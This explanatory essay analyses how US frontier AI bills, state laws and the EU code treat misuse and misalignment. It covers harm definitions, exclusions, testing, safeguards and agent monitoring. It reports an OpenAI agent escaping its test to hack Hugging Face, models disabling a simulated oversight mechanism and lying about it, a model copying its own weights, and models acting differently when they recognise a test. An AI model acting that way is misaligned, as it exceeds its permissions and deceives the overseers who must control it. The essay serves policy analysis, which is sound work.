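# Misuse and misalignment in frontier AI bills: which safety provisions fit which risk

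## The two risks and the parts of a frontier AI bill

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws about the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. They respond mainly to the risks of misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, where a model does harm that nobody asked of it. Drafters often cover both in one bill, sometimes in one sentence of its definitions, but a measure that works well against one may do very little about the other.

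Two bills before the US Congress show the difficulty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require outside assessment of the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Sponsors introduced both bills on July 23, 2026, and neither is law. The kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, had outlined a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in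 force, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out.

### Whose intention does the harm follow?

One question separates misuse from misalignment: whose intention does the harm follow?

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm that the person intends. For example, a man who wants to spread a disease asks a chatbot how to grow the pathogen, and the chatbot explains. If people die as a result, he intended their deaths, and the model did what he told it to do.

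Misalignment occurs when a model pursues a goal, or takes an action, that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Suppose a company gives a job on one set of machines to an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. If the agent breaks into somebody else's machines along the way without being told to, that is misalignment.

Something close to the second story happened in July 2026. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. That company was Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The example isn't a perfect fit, because OpenAI did want the agent to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI's own account, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, was that the test "prompts models to pursue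 advanced exploitation".

The same act can therefore be either misuse or misalignment. A break-in by a model is misuse if a user ordered it and misalignment if no one did. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also distinguish the risks by which actor has bad intent, because defenses against bad people differ a good deal from defenses against a bad AI system. However, they define both risks as harm that goes against the developer's wishes, which leaves out a developer who uses its own model to harm someone. For reading laws, the plainer definition of misuse as harm that the person using the model intends is safer.

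The distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't require models to have inner lives, though some people are reasonably uneasy with talk of what a model "intends." *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, defines deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness. A drafter can likewise define "goal" as the result that a system's behavior steers toward.

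Sloppy instructions are a bigger problem for the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Whether the researchers intended this is unclear, because "at all costs" could be read as permission. The case probably belongs under misalignment, since an instruction to work hard does not normally include disabling oversight, but a company's lawyers could dispute that.

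Reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that does exactly what its users want will also help a user who wants to release a pathogen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to get models to do what people intend, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They don't think this tradeoff is inevitable, since some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid it. A legislator who wants safer models therefore has two goals that can conflict.

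### Ordinary malfunctions and wider social effects

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (another name for misuse), malfunctions and systemic risks. They discuss misalignment under malfunctions, as a condition that makes loss of control more likely, rather than under its own heading. The same chapter covers unreliability, such as invented legal citations, buggy code and bad medical advice.

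Plain unreliability is different from misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. They call this a mistake, and one of their remedies for mistakes is a more capable model. That would not fix misalignment, because a more capable system steering toward the wrong result would reach it faster. In practice the two can be hard to separate, and a law that covers only "unintended" conduct may catch both.

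Loss of control is narrower than misalignment. It means that the people responsible for a model can no longer direct, correct or stop it. An agent that enters the wrong network while its operator can still shut it down is misaligned but under control. Bills use the phrase differently or, like the FRONTIER Act, use it without defining it. Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. Their evidence stopped at December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, so that judgment may be out of date.

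Systemic risks, in their sense, are harms to society that arise when very many people use AI, such as fewer openings for young workers and weaker habits of critical thinking. No single person or event causes these harms, and frontier bills mostly don't address them. The term can confuse anyone who reads European law alongside American bills, because the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most powerful models, which is much closer to what frontier bills cover.

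### Models, weights and the people around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge of capability. No statute can measure the leading edge directly, so drafters use a proxy, usually the computing power or money spent on training. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices.

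Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what customers do and cut them off, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, making the model open-weight. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. A legal duty to switch off a model therefore has little effect once its weights are public.

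Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Uplift matters to drafters because a model that only repeats information from a library book adds nothing. It is also hard to measure well. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking a biological or chemical weapon. Bengio and colleagues add that thorough studies of uplift are rare and expensive.

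The people involved are the developer, who trains the model; the operator, who runs it or builds a service on it; and the user, who gives it tasks. If a hospital builds an assistant on a licensed model, the hospital is the operator and its nurses are users. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI apparently did in July when it tested its own agent. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on all three terms without defining them.

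### The parts of a bill, in the order in which they act

A frontier AI bill's coverage threshold determines which companies must follow its other provisions. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that offers a qualifying system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The lowest includes any developer of a frontier model. A "large" developer must also have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. None of these dollar thresholds depends on whether a model poses a misuse or misalignment risk.

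The harm definition specifies which harms the law covers, by their size and often by how they come about. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Preventive duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a very large developer must also retain a licensed outside body to assess whether its precautions are adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a company to be able to stop its system, whether or not it ever has to. Reporting duties apply afterward and require companies to tell the government that something has happened, which the AI Kill Switch Act gives them 15 days to do.

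A trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before a duty or a power applies. To issue an emergency order under the kill switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, while the other bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an approaching danger. The kill switch bill also uses "covered incident" to define harm and to set what must be reported, so a gap in the term affects all three provisions. The term excludes events in structured testing, for example, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would reach an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

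The remedy is what then happens to the model. A shutdown remedy stops the model for everyone, by the developer's decision or on a government order. An account-level remedy blocks one user, account or pattern of use while the model keeps running for others. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to do both.

The last part of a bill is the penalty. A company that defied an emergency order would face up to $20 million a day under the kill switch bill and up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act, which would also make willful violations a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

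### Four questions for any provision

Whether a provision fits a risk depends on four things:

1. Where does the harmful intention lie?
2. Who can remove the cause?
3. Does stopping the model stop the harm?
4. Can anyone detect the event in time?

In the pathogen case, the intent to cause harm comes from the man. A biology student may ask the same model a similar question for a good reason and get a good answer. The developer can't remove the man's intent, but it can take one tool away from him by closing his account and tightening its safeguards. The police can arrest him, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen his order and refuse it. If he runs an open-weight model at home, the developer has no account to close.

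Shutting down the model is of limited use here. If he already has the instructions, a shutdown can't take them back. If he is still asking, blocking his account ends the help just as surely and leaves the student's service running. A full shutdown would do more only if the safeguards had failed so widely that many people like him could get through, or if the developer couldn't tell which accounts were his. Even then, he might turn to a different model. Researchers call the danger a model adds beyond what is already available its marginal risk. Where that is close to zero, a shutdown does almost nothing to reduce the danger.

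Growing a pathogen is slow, so there may be plenty of time to detect misuse, but detection is difficult because the developer sees only a conversation, and much of it looks like ordinary science. Users can also rephrase a request or break it into smaller steps, and Bengio and colleagues report that this still sometimes gets past safeguards.

No person intended the agent to break into the wrong network, so the source of the break-in is in the model. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights and presumably has the same tendency, so closing one account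 does not remove the fault from the other copies.

In principle, the developer can remove this cause by retraining, but alignment is still an open scientific problem, and penalties for bad behavior can produce a model that evades its monitors. The operator can act faster by cutting off the agent's network access. Stopping the model also prevents further harm if it runs on machines the operator controls, because each step of the break-in needs the model to be running, but it can't undo the theft of data already taken. Stopping it may not be enough if the agent has already copied its weights elsewhere. On the evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably carry out the steps needed to do this, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers, though in at least one laboratory study a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights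 to a new server.

Stopping an agent in time may mean stopping it within minutes. Its actions can leave logs on its operator's systems, a record nobody has for a person working alone in a garage, but someone has to read those logs while the agent works. Testing before release is a weaker safeguard than it was, because models now regularly produce outputs that identify a test as a test, and some behave differently when they do.

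## How bills define the harms they cover

A drafter may want to cover both misuse, such as a person using AI to develop a pathogen, and misalignment, such as an AI agent entering a network without authorization. The drafter can write a single definition with a branch for each kind of harm, give each risk its own name, or write a bill about one risk and leave the other to a different bill. The choice affects the rest of the bill, because duties and powers usually attach to whatever the definition covers.

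### One definition with several limbs

The FRONTIER Act relies on a single definition. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Its central term is "catastrophic risk." In the U.S. House of Representatives text, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

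- It gives help with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and the help is not publicly available (the weapons limb).
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it (the unsupervised-conduct limb).
- It evades the control of its developer or of a user (the evasion limb).

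"Limb" is the lawyers' word for one of several alternatives in a definition, any of which is enough.

The weapons limb is about misuse, where the model helps somebody get a weapon. The evasion limb is about misalignment, though the bill doesn't define "evading control." The model itself has to do the evading. If a thief copies the weights and runs them, the developer has lost control, but the model hasn't evaded it, and what the thief does next is misuse. The same is true if a developer deliberately gives up control by publishing its weights.

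The unsupervised-conduct limb can cover either misuse or misalignment, because it depends on whether a human was supervising the agent, regardless of what anyone intended. Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to lock hospitals' files until they pay, then leaves it to run unsupervised. The limb applies, and he intended the harm. It also applies if a different unsupervised agent locks the same files because that is a quick way to finish an unrelated job, though nobody intended the harm. This has a practical advantage, because investigators can often establish from logs that nobody was supervising an agent long before they can establish whose idea the attack was.

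It also leaves a gap, because the limb no longer applies if the extortionist approves each step, even though the harm to the hospitals is the same. The weapons limb might still cover him, since the model is arguably helping with a cyber weapon. A closely supervised fraud that steals $2 billion is harder to fit under any limb, because fraud is not a weapon and the model has not evaded anyone. The drafters may have been content to leave such fraud to ordinary criminal law.

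The bill covers conduct that would be a crime if an individual committed it, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a model can commit murder. But murder and theft depend partly on intent, and the bill doesn't specify what intent to attribute to the hypothetical individual. A court could use the user's intent in a misuse case, but in a misalignment case no user intended the harm, so the court would presumably have to infer a purpose from the model's behavior.

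Plain malfunctions mostly fall outside these definitions. An agent that burns out a power line by mistake has not committed a cyberattack or a listed crime, or escaped anyone's control, however costly the blackout is.

The opening words of the definition also fit the two risks differently. "Foreseeable" suits misuse fairly well, because a developer can test how much its model helps a novice. Misaligned behavior is by definition unplanned, so a developer could argue that it did not foresee it. That argument is weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, at least for agents that attack networks. The definition also covers "development, storage, use, or deployment," so it applies to models that no customer has used. A law about misalignment needs to cover such models, because a misaligned agent can do damage from inside a company's own test. For misuse, "storage" is useful because it covers the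 risk that someone steals the weights.

The "single incident" requirement probably excludes more harm from misuse than from misalignment. If a thousand criminals each use the same model to steal $2 million from a different victim, the damage is $2 billion, but most people would count a thousand incidents. If a thousand copies of a faulty model did the same thing unprompted, a lawyer could argue that one defect makes one incident. The definitions section does not define "incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, found that the state laws had the single-incident requirement and the draft did not. The sponsors must have added it before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

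### What the exclusions remove

The bill takes several things back out of "catastrophic risk," and two of these exclusions matter mainly for misuse.

One filter, for public information, appears twice. The weapons limb covers only assistance "that is not publicly available," and a separate exclusion removes information that people can get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a broad, general-purpose AI model). Both are based on the idea of uplift, or how much a model adds to what people could already do. But if anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same dangerous help, a developer can't use the exclusion to excuse its own model by pointing to the free one. It might try that argument under the weapons limb, because help from a free download is arguably "publicly available."

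Both versions also apply more clearly to information than to skill. A model may use only published facts to work out why a novice's experiment failed, but no published source contains that diagnosis. "Assistance" is broader than "information" and probably covers the diagnosis, but a developer could dispute that.

None of this has much bearing on misalignment. The exclusion applies to information that a model outputs, not to an agent's actions, and an agent that breaks into a hospital's network with a published technique does as much damage as one that invents its own.

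The other exclusion is for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. A gang that steals $1.5 billion might use a chatbot to polish its emails and do everything else with ordinary hacking tools. Without some such limit, the chatbot's developer would have to treat nearly every large crime as its own risk. When a misaligned agent does the harm itself, it is harder to deny that the model contributed. But the developer could still blame the software that the operator built around the model, since an agent usually acts through it.

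Another exclusion, for the lawful activity of the federal government, could affect either risk. It plainly covers a lawful military cyber operation, but it is unclear whether it also covers an AI agent that escapes during a lawful government project.

A single definition works even when nobody yet knows who intended the harm, and the drafter doesn't have to write every duty twice. But the drafter loses the chance to treat the parts of the definition differently. The FRONTIER Act's risk plans and emergency orders rest on the whole definition, so the government could use the same power whether a chatbot helps a poisoner or an agent escapes its developer.

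### State laws and the EU's longer list

State drafters used this pattern first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with the EU's rules and with voluntary commitments, up to June 2026. All six bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control. The current bills set the harm threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

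California's SB 1047 is the oldest of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting a signature in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum. By July, Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes the FRONTIER Act would displace.

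The veto of SB 1047 seems to have had little effect on which kinds of harm drafters cover. The bill's successors kept its broad categories of harm but dropped duties such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which CSIS calls one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

A state bill that leaves loss of control out of its definition of harm probably has a smaller gap than it seems. Most of the large-scale damage an escaped model could do would involve a cyberattack or another serious crime with no human in charge, and all six bills cover that. The omission would matter if an escaped model caused a disaster without doing anything the bill lists.

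The EU defines harm more broadly. Its Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act, and its list of systemic risks includes societal ones such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS adds that the EU approach counts infrastructure disruption and environmental harm, while American bills count casualties and financial losses. If a political campaign used a model to send millions of voters tailored lies, causing no deaths or property damage, the FRONTIER Act would not treat that as a catastrophic risk, but the EU code could treat it as a systemic one.

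Manipulation, like unsupervised conduct, can come from misuse or misalignment. A campaign manager can order it, or a model can learn in training that exploiting people's feelings gets better ratings. The EU's longer list therefore covers more of both risks. But it is also vaguer, because a company can count deaths more easily than it can decide when a violation of rights is large enough to matter.

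The American definitions are similar, but their small differences would matter more under Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The revision would let stricter state laws stay in force, so a developer could have to work with several nearly identical definitions at once and would need to know whether the threshold was 50 deaths or 100.

### Bills about one risk

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, focused on misuse. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on December 19, 2024. Its findings are about "bad actors," terrorists and hostile governments, and it proposed a new Commerce Department office to review frontier models before deployment. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws, has the full text and lists the bill as defunct.

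The office could have blocked a model's deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It could not have required tests for any other risk. It would have measured each model against a baseline, which the senators defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without a covered frontier model.

This baseline puts uplift into law almost directly, and it works better than the FRONTIER Act's public-information filter. The novice with the failed experiment gets help that he could not easily have found elsewhere, and that help counts even if each fact was already in print.

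The timing also suits misuse, because the review would come before a developer gave anyone outside its custody access to the model, and most misusers need that access. The review could come too late for a misaligned agent, since the bill doesn't count in-house testing as deployment. The tests would have helped a little with misalignment, because a model that can't write a working exploit can't use one unprompted either. But they would not have shown whether a model that can help a person do harm would also do it unasked.

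New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a September 2026 bill that takes the same approach, the American AI Security Act, introduced by Representative Josh Gottheimer. The bill would give the National Security Agency full access to new versions of the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to determine whether someone could use a model to launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

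Gottheimer also has a bill with the Republican Mike Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that addresses the other risk. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported it early that month as a response to the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, would produce national standards on the control of AI agents, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. The guidelines would direct organizations on how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that falls under accepted uses, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

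"Rogue" would be a poor word to use in the definition. New Jersey 101.5 reports that some researchers think it unnecessarily humanizes an AI system that was working on a goal set by people, and a company's lawyers would surely make the same argument. A test of accepted uses avoids that dispute, but it also makes the bill cover more than the misalignment its title suggests. A hospital that finds an unknown agent on its network wants it removed whether it escaped from a laboratory or a criminal sent it. The bill could therefore help against the misuse of agents, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

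A bill that covers only misuse or only misalignment can define the harm in a way that closely follows how it happens, as the uplift baseline does, but it leaves the other risk uncovered. Gottheimer has tried to cover both with a pair of bills, but Congress might pass only one.

### Separate names for each risk

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) has separate terms for misuse and misalignment. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy testing program to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to produce an "adverse AI incident." These incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario," "scheming behavior," and the risk of "weaponization" by hostile states, foreign terrorist groups or other enemies of the United States. They also include threats to critical infrastructure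 and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. An attempt at any of these also counts, and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

The weaponization item covers misuse, but its coverage depends heavily on who the user is. A hostile state qualifies, while a man with a pathogen may not if he belongs to no group and has no quarrel with the government. The FRONTIER Act's weapons limb covers him regardless of who he is.

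The misalignment terms are too broad. The definition of "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven alternatives. Some are serious, such as a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms or pursues goals its designers and operators did not intend. But another is a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators," which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when the operator has set a limit of 500. This definition is far wider than the *International AI Safety Report*'s use of the term.

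The same words also blur the distinction between misuse and loss of control. If the man with the pathogen uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and the model answers him, the model has deviated from its developer's rules. His misuse then counts as a loss-of-control scenario, even though the model did what he wanted.

The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior to deceive a system's human designers or operators, including by hiding its capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. The definition leaves out users, so a model that lies only to its user isn't scheming. It apparently does cover a model that follows a fraudster's instructions to hide the fraudster's activity from the operator.

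These faults would be dangerous in a law that let an official shut a model down. They do less harm in S. 2938, which would set up a testing program. An incident doesn't by itself bring a penalty or a shutdown under the bill, so an overbroad definition would mostly waste testers' time. A developer would have to take part in the program before deploying its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it refused.

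Naming risks separately lets a drafter attach a different remedy to each. Hawley and Blumenthal haven't done this yet, since their bill covers every kind of incident with the same program. But within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with standards "ensuring alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses." The plan could recommend one response to scheming and another to weaponization, which would be harder if the bill used a single term for all risks.

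### Where the bills stand

None of the federal bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse. S. 5616 lapsed at the end of the previous Congress because its sponsors had introduced it only two weeks earlier. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it still unclear what shape AI legislation would take. In its overview *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found bipartisan interest in several areas but expected divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has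 bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on S. 2938, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Accounts conflict on whether the Stop Rogue AI Act had been introduced. WLRN listed it in mid-September among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced, while the Indian news agency IANS described it as introduced on September 21 in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

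| Bill or law | Status in December 2026 | Misuse wording | Misalignment wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House; revision under way | Weapons "assistance that is not publicly available"; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight | The same unsupervised conduct; "evading control of such developer or a user" |
| California SB 1047 | Dead; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | In CSIS's summary: weapons risks and cyberattacks | In CSIS's summary: serious crimes with minimal human control |
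| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | SB 53 and RAISE: signed in 2025. SB 315: passed in 2026; on Trahan's list of state statutes by July | The same categories as SB 1047 | The same category as SB 1047; most state bills add loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice | Accompanies the AI Act, which the EU enacted in 2024 | Weapons risks, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation | Loss of control; manipulation that nobody ordered could also count |
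| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Defunct | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks above a no-model baseline | None of its own |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Use of a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons | None reported |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September 2026; reports conflict on introduction | None of its own, though it could reach agents that criminals send | Agents acting outside accepted uses |
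| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Pending in the Senate | "Weaponization by a foreign adversary," a terrorist group or another adversary | "Loss-of-control scenario"; "scheming behavior" |

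## Preventive duties: testing, safeguards, access and security

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act would require it nationally. Each defines that risk to include both misuse and misalignment, so one document has to deal with both. But most measures a developer could include work mainly against one or the other.

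### Testing what a model can do and what it does unasked

A capability test measures what a model can do, or what a person could achieve with its help. Testers might ask the model hard questions about virology or have it attack a practice network. They try to get the model's best performance, so they often turn its safeguards off.

A test of tendencies measures what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers might give an agent an ordinary office job, leave a password where it could find it, and see whether it uses the password. If the testers pushed the agent to use the password, they couldn't tell whether it would have done so unprompted.

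A good result on a test of a model's capabilities is weak evidence that its tendencies are safe, and vice versa. Suppose a model completes a thousand office tasks without attempting a cyberattack, though it could design a serious one. Its tendencies look fine, but a criminal could still ask it for the attack. A weaker model might get every virology question wrong, and so be useless to a bioterrorist, but also delete the records of its own mistakes, which would make it unsafe to run a hospital's network.

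The exception is a model that can't do something at all, since it can't do it unasked either. A very poor score on a capability test is therefore reassuring about both misuse and misalignment, though fewer models will score that poorly as the technology improves. The score would also be misleading if the model hid its capabilities during the test.

The laws describe testing mainly in terms of capability. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk," and how it assesses each model against them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has nearly the same wording. Because evading control takes capability, a developer would have to consider whether its model could escape monitoring. But the developer could apparently comply without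 testing whether the model tries to escape it.

### The biology trial

Even for misuse, a capability test can be a poor guide to risk, because a model that does well on virology questions may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

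The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Neither group received a protocol, so participants had to work out how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type that gene therapies use as a carrier. These tasks and two supporting ones, pipetting and measuring RNA, stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

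Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had more people reach 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

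The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants' records show that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which may explain why AI didn't help more.

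The trial doesn't prove that AI can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are now more than a year old, and people may have become better at using them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, while a real attacker would have to find materials and put the whole process together. The trial is a good reason not to base a misuse threshold on written tests alone, because those tests seem to have overstated how much a novice would gain, at least in mid-2025.

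The trial provides no evidence about misalignment, because the researchers had set every task and the participants wanted the help they got.

### Safeguards and access controls

How much someone gains from misusing a model in practice also depends on how well its safeguards work, which a trial without classifiers can't measure. The *International AI Safety Report* found that users can still sometimes get past safeguards, so it matters how much an imperfect safeguard achieves.

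If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. The people with AI in the biology trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over 37 sessions, the average attendance across the whole trial. Someone who tried similar work through a commercial service would give the developer hundreds of chances to notice, if it reviewed the account's whole history as well as single messages. Even then, many of the prompts could pass for ordinary biology.

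Safeguards of this kind do much less about misalignment. If a user asks an agent to tidy up some servers and the agent breaks into a neighboring network, there was no harmful request to refuse. An output filter might still stop the agent from writing the attack code, even though the user didn't ask for it. But a developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities has a good reason to turn the filter off.

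Refusals can also block legitimate work, because the same request can be dangerous from one person and useful from another. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both want a model to find flaws in the hospital's software. Identity checks let a developer find out who is asking, and tiered access lets it reserve the strongest capabilities for people it has vetted. In a similar arrangement, participants in the biology trial could use models without classifiers, but only on the study's devices and during study hours.

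Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 expressly requires identity checks or tiered access, but both require a developer releasing a new model to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions," which could include such measures. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay the public report if it first deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and sends the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. For example, a developer could give a model with strong hacking abilities to a few software companies, let them fix the flaws the model finds, and publish the report when it releases the model more widely.

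Vetting users is an uncertain protection against misalignment. Even if the hospital's security team is honest, its agent could attack the wrong network. The danger may be greater in the trusted tier, where the model has fewer filters and more powerful tools. But a restricted release means fewer copies are running, probably among people who know what to look for.

### Monitoring the model's own actions

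Account monitoring is meant to detect users with bad intentions. Catching a misaligned agent requires monitoring the agent itself, including which files it opens, which machines it contacts and whether it changes its own logs. An operator can also limit what the agent can access and require a person to approve risky steps.

Monitoring an agent's command log also has some value against misuse. If a customer orders an agent to attack a hospital, the commands in the log will look much the same as if the agent had attacked on its own. Monitoring won't help against someone who wants to grow a pathogen, because the model only gives that person advice and there are no commands to check.

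Monitoring for misalignment has to begin inside the developer's company. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so a duty that applied only at release would have come too late.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms." This is the clearest misalignment provision in either framework duty, and it partly makes up for the law's emphasis on capability.

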